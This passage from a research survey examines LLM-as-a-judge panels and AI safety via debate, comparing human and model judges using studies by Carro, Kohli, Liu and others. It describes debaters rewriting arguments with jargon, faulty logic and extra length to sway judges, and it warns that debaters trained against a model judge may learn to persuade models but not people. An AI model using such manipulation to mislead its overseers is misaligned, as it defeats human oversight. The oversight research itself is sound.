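Panels can also reduce inconsistency. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed judges the same pairs of answers in both orders and counted how often the verdicts conflicted. On pairs that differed clearly in quality, the conflict rate was 13.3% for the most consistent of three weaker models and 11.6% when the three voted. For three stronger models, voting lowered the rate only from 7.2% to 6.7%. Gains on closely matched answers were small for both panels. The test doesn't measure accuracy, so a panel that always preferred the wrong answer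 in both orders would get a perfect score.

Two or three judges seem to give most of the benefit. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports that using just two judges reduced bias in sentiment and toxicity ratings, and that using more than three brought little further improvement.

Disagreement within a panel helps developers decide what a person should check. When Kohli's nine judges all agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, but when any of them disagreed, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. A developer with limited time for human review should therefore start with the split decisions. Sampling the unanimous ones is still worthwhile, since about one in eleven was wrong.

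A low average correlation can hide a group of judges that make the same mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found 319 pairs on which the majority of ten small-model judges was wrong. Removing one cluster of judges with similar errors corrected the verdict on 104 of those pairs. They also constructed a case in which such a group made the majority less reliable even though the panel's effective number of judges appeared to rise from 3.4 to 6.0. They recommend using about 100 trusted examples to check for shared mistakes and choose a voting rule.

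When choosing a second judge for proposer–critic debate, it is most useful to ask how many of the first judge's mistakes it would catch. In the invented pilot results earlier, the judge with a critique accepted 110 of 120 right answers and 26 of 80 wrong ones. Suppose a second judge would reject 14 of those 26 wrong answers and 9 of the 110 right ones. If both judges must accept an answer, the panel accepts 101 right answers and 12 wrong ones. The false-positive rate falls from 32.5% to 15%, and Youden's J rises from 0.59 to 0.69. A candidate with better overall accuracy that rejected only 5 of the 26 would be a worse addition.

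The judges in these panel studies saw no outside critique. In a critique protocol, all the judges would normally read the same one. If they tend to adopt the critic's opinion, they will also adopt its mistakes, which could make their errors more alike than when they see only the answers. A developer should measure how correlated the judges' errors are with the critique included, and could try giving each judge a different critic.

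### People and models judging the same debates

Carro and colleagues provide the most direct recent comparison of human and model judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated subjects such as mirror life and exascale computing. One defended a true statement and the other a false one, each in three turns of up to 100 words. For example, one debater argued that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other that the country had funded research into them and then lost interest. Judges chose between the statements before and after the debate.

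The human part of the study had 507 participants across five conditions. Among the 92 who judged a debate alone, the number who were right rose from 38 (41.3%) to 53 (57.6%). With a single consultant instead of a debate, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The table compares these people with models that had no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before the debate | After | p |
|---|---|---|---|
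| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

The human result is less certain than its p-value suggests. This group happened to start below chance, so accuracy would have risen to about 50% if everyone had just guessed again. The final 57.6% also has a margin of error of about 10 points. However, another 127 people read a debate and then discussed it with others, and their accuracy had already risen from 52.0% to 63.0% before the discussion. That increase wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.118), but it makes a real benefit more likely. Across both groups, people were right 61.3% of the time after reading a debate.

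#### Why the results don't isolate family

Claude Sonnet 4, which shares a family with the debaters, became less accurate, while GPT-5.2, which doesn't, became more accurate. This doesn't show that an unrelated judge is better, because the two models differ in more than family and Claude Sonnet 4 was the only Claude judge. The other unrelated judges didn't consistently benefit either. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o hardly changed, and Gemma-3-4B did far worse than Claude Sonnet 4.

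The contrast also depended on the instructions. In another set of runs, Carro and colleagues told each judge to hold either a true or a false belief about the general topic. GPT-5.2's gain shrank to one point, while GPT-4o gained 7.1 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 9.9. Claude Sonnet 4 lost 1.5 points, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

To separate the effect of model family from these other differences, researchers would need to repeat the debates with GPT debaters and include more than one judge from each family. If relatedness were the cause, GPT judges should then do worse and Claude judges better.

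### Voting and discussion

Carro and colleagues also grouped the human participants' individual decisions into small panels. After a debate, a majority vote was right in 62.5% of 72 panels, and a vote weighted by each person's confidence was right in 65.3%, the highest figure for any human protocol. The two methods differ by only two panels. Individuals were already right 61.3% of the time after a debate, so most of the improvement seems to have come from reading the debate rather than from voting.

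Judges' confidence gave some indication of their accuracy. Those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judges were that confident. This is a reason to record confidence, particularly if the developer can leave doubtful cases undecided.

The results from model panels are harder to interpret because Carro and colleagues gave the judges opposite beliefs. The correct belief had a majority of one in half the panels, and the wrong belief had a majority of one in the other half. If every judge kept its belief, a simple vote would therefore be right half the time by design. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, voting was right 53.8% of the time and weighted voting 55.3%, but these results are weak evidence about panels whose errors arise naturally.

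Discussion among the judges improved diverse panels but not uniform ones. With seven judges drawn at random from five GPT, Claude and Gemini models, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% during the discussion (p = 0.006). With seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, it fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a change that could be chance. In the diverse panels, judges in the minority corrected a wrong answer more often (27.8%) than they gave up a correct one (11.1%). In the uniform panels, they gave up a correct answer more often (16.5%) than they corrected a wrong one (8.6%).

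These results can't show that mixed families caused the benefit. The judges in the diverse panels also played people of different backgrounds, and those panels were more accurate to begin with. Weighted voting among seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 reached 62.1%, so a simple vote of diverse judges might have done as well as the discussion, but Carro and colleagues didn't test voting in those panels.

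Other evidence favours collecting votes separately. Forcing three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Laddha and colleagues found that debates between judges always ended up less accurate than the strongest participant alone. When Yang and colleagues paired a small Qwen3 judge with the much stronger GLM-5.1, the pair's accuracy rose 24 points during the debate to 89.7%, just below the 90.0% that GLM-5.1 scored alone. Discussion did not improve people's accuracy either, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

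### Mistakes that human judges make

People can be swayed by how a debater argues, even when the evidence stays the same. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with 369 human judges and AI-written debates about four detective stories. One debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both debaters had read the story, but the judges hadn't.

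In most debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a particular weakness. Each rewrite used one of four techniques: relying on first impressions, using faulty logic, adding jargon or making the arguments longer. The researchers applied each technique to both true and false sides to separate its effect from the strength of the case. On average, the techniques shifted verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was significant by itself, so the study can't show which technique shifts verdicts most.

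Before recruiting people, Liu and colleagues had six models judge every rewritten debate. They kept a debate only if it moved at least one model towards the manipulated side and none away from it. The 8.6-point figure therefore comes from manipulation that had already worked on a model, and doesn't measure the effect of a typical long or jargon-filled argument. Training could select persuasive arguments in a similar way, but in this study the researchers told the debaters to use the techniques.

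Speaking order may matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But every version of a story used the same order, so this comparison is between two stories and two others, and some of the difference may come from the stories themselves. A person who has read a debate in one order can't judge it fresh in the other, so a developer with several human judges should show each order to half of them.

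Only 30% of participants correctly identified which side contained the manipulation, and they chose the manipulated side less often than the rest (48% against 63%). People whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Perhaps better judges look for physical evidence anyway, so only another experiment could show whether a checklist or an instruction to look for it helps.

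### Whether a weak model can stand in for a person

Many researchers, including Kenton and colleagues, use weaker models in place of human judges, mostly because people are slow and expensive. Feng and colleagues estimate that 19,500 comparisons of difficult answers would cost under $7 with a cheap model, while human judges would cost about $82,000 and take about 100 days. But a weak model is a fair substitute only if it responds to the protocol as people would.

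Results from model judges sometimes match those from human judges. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) had people and models judge debates about a text they could not read. Debate raised accuracy from 60% to 88% for people and from 48% to 76% for models, a gain of 28 points for both. Consultancy raised it by 18 points for people but only 6 for models. Testing only model judges would have shown the correct ranking of the two protocols and the correct gain from debate, but would have greatly understated how much consultancy helps people.

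In Carro and colleagues' experiments, the model judges started with far more correct answers than the human judges did. Giving about half of the models a true belief about the topic and the other half a false one lowered their average initial accuracy to about 52%, close to the 48% for people. Even then, no model gained as much from a debate as the people who judged alone, and some hardly changed, so matching the starting accuracy doesn't make a model a good substitute for a person. A model instructed to believe something may also respond differently from a person who actually believes it, especially since the same prompt told the model to change its mind if the debate was convincing.

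Models and people may also share fewer mistakes than their similar scores suggest. Kohli estimated that ten people count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models on the same questions. The comparison favours people, because the answer key was their own majority opinion, so a mistake that most of them shared would have counted as correct. A single person is not a reliable standard either. When Feng and colleagues gave the two orders of each pair to different graduate students, the verdicts conflicted on 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which judged both orders itself, gave conflicting verdicts on 7.2% and 25.0%, but it is easier for one judge to be consistent than for two to agree.

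A weak model is therefore suitable for trying out prompts, but testing whether a protocol helps people requires human judges. If each person judges one debate, detecting a difference between 50% accuracy in one group and 60% in another takes nearly 400 people per group.

Someone who wants to use a model for the remaining work can check it on the same debates that people judged, comparing how much each protocol changes human and model accuracy and whether the same debates mislead both. If people choose the false side in 30% of all debates but in 60% of those that misled the model, the model's errors help predict human errors. If the figure is 30% in both cases, the model's errors don't help the developer predict which arguments will mislead people. The check needs repeating after any training against the model judge, because the debaters may have learned arguments that persuade the model but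 not people.
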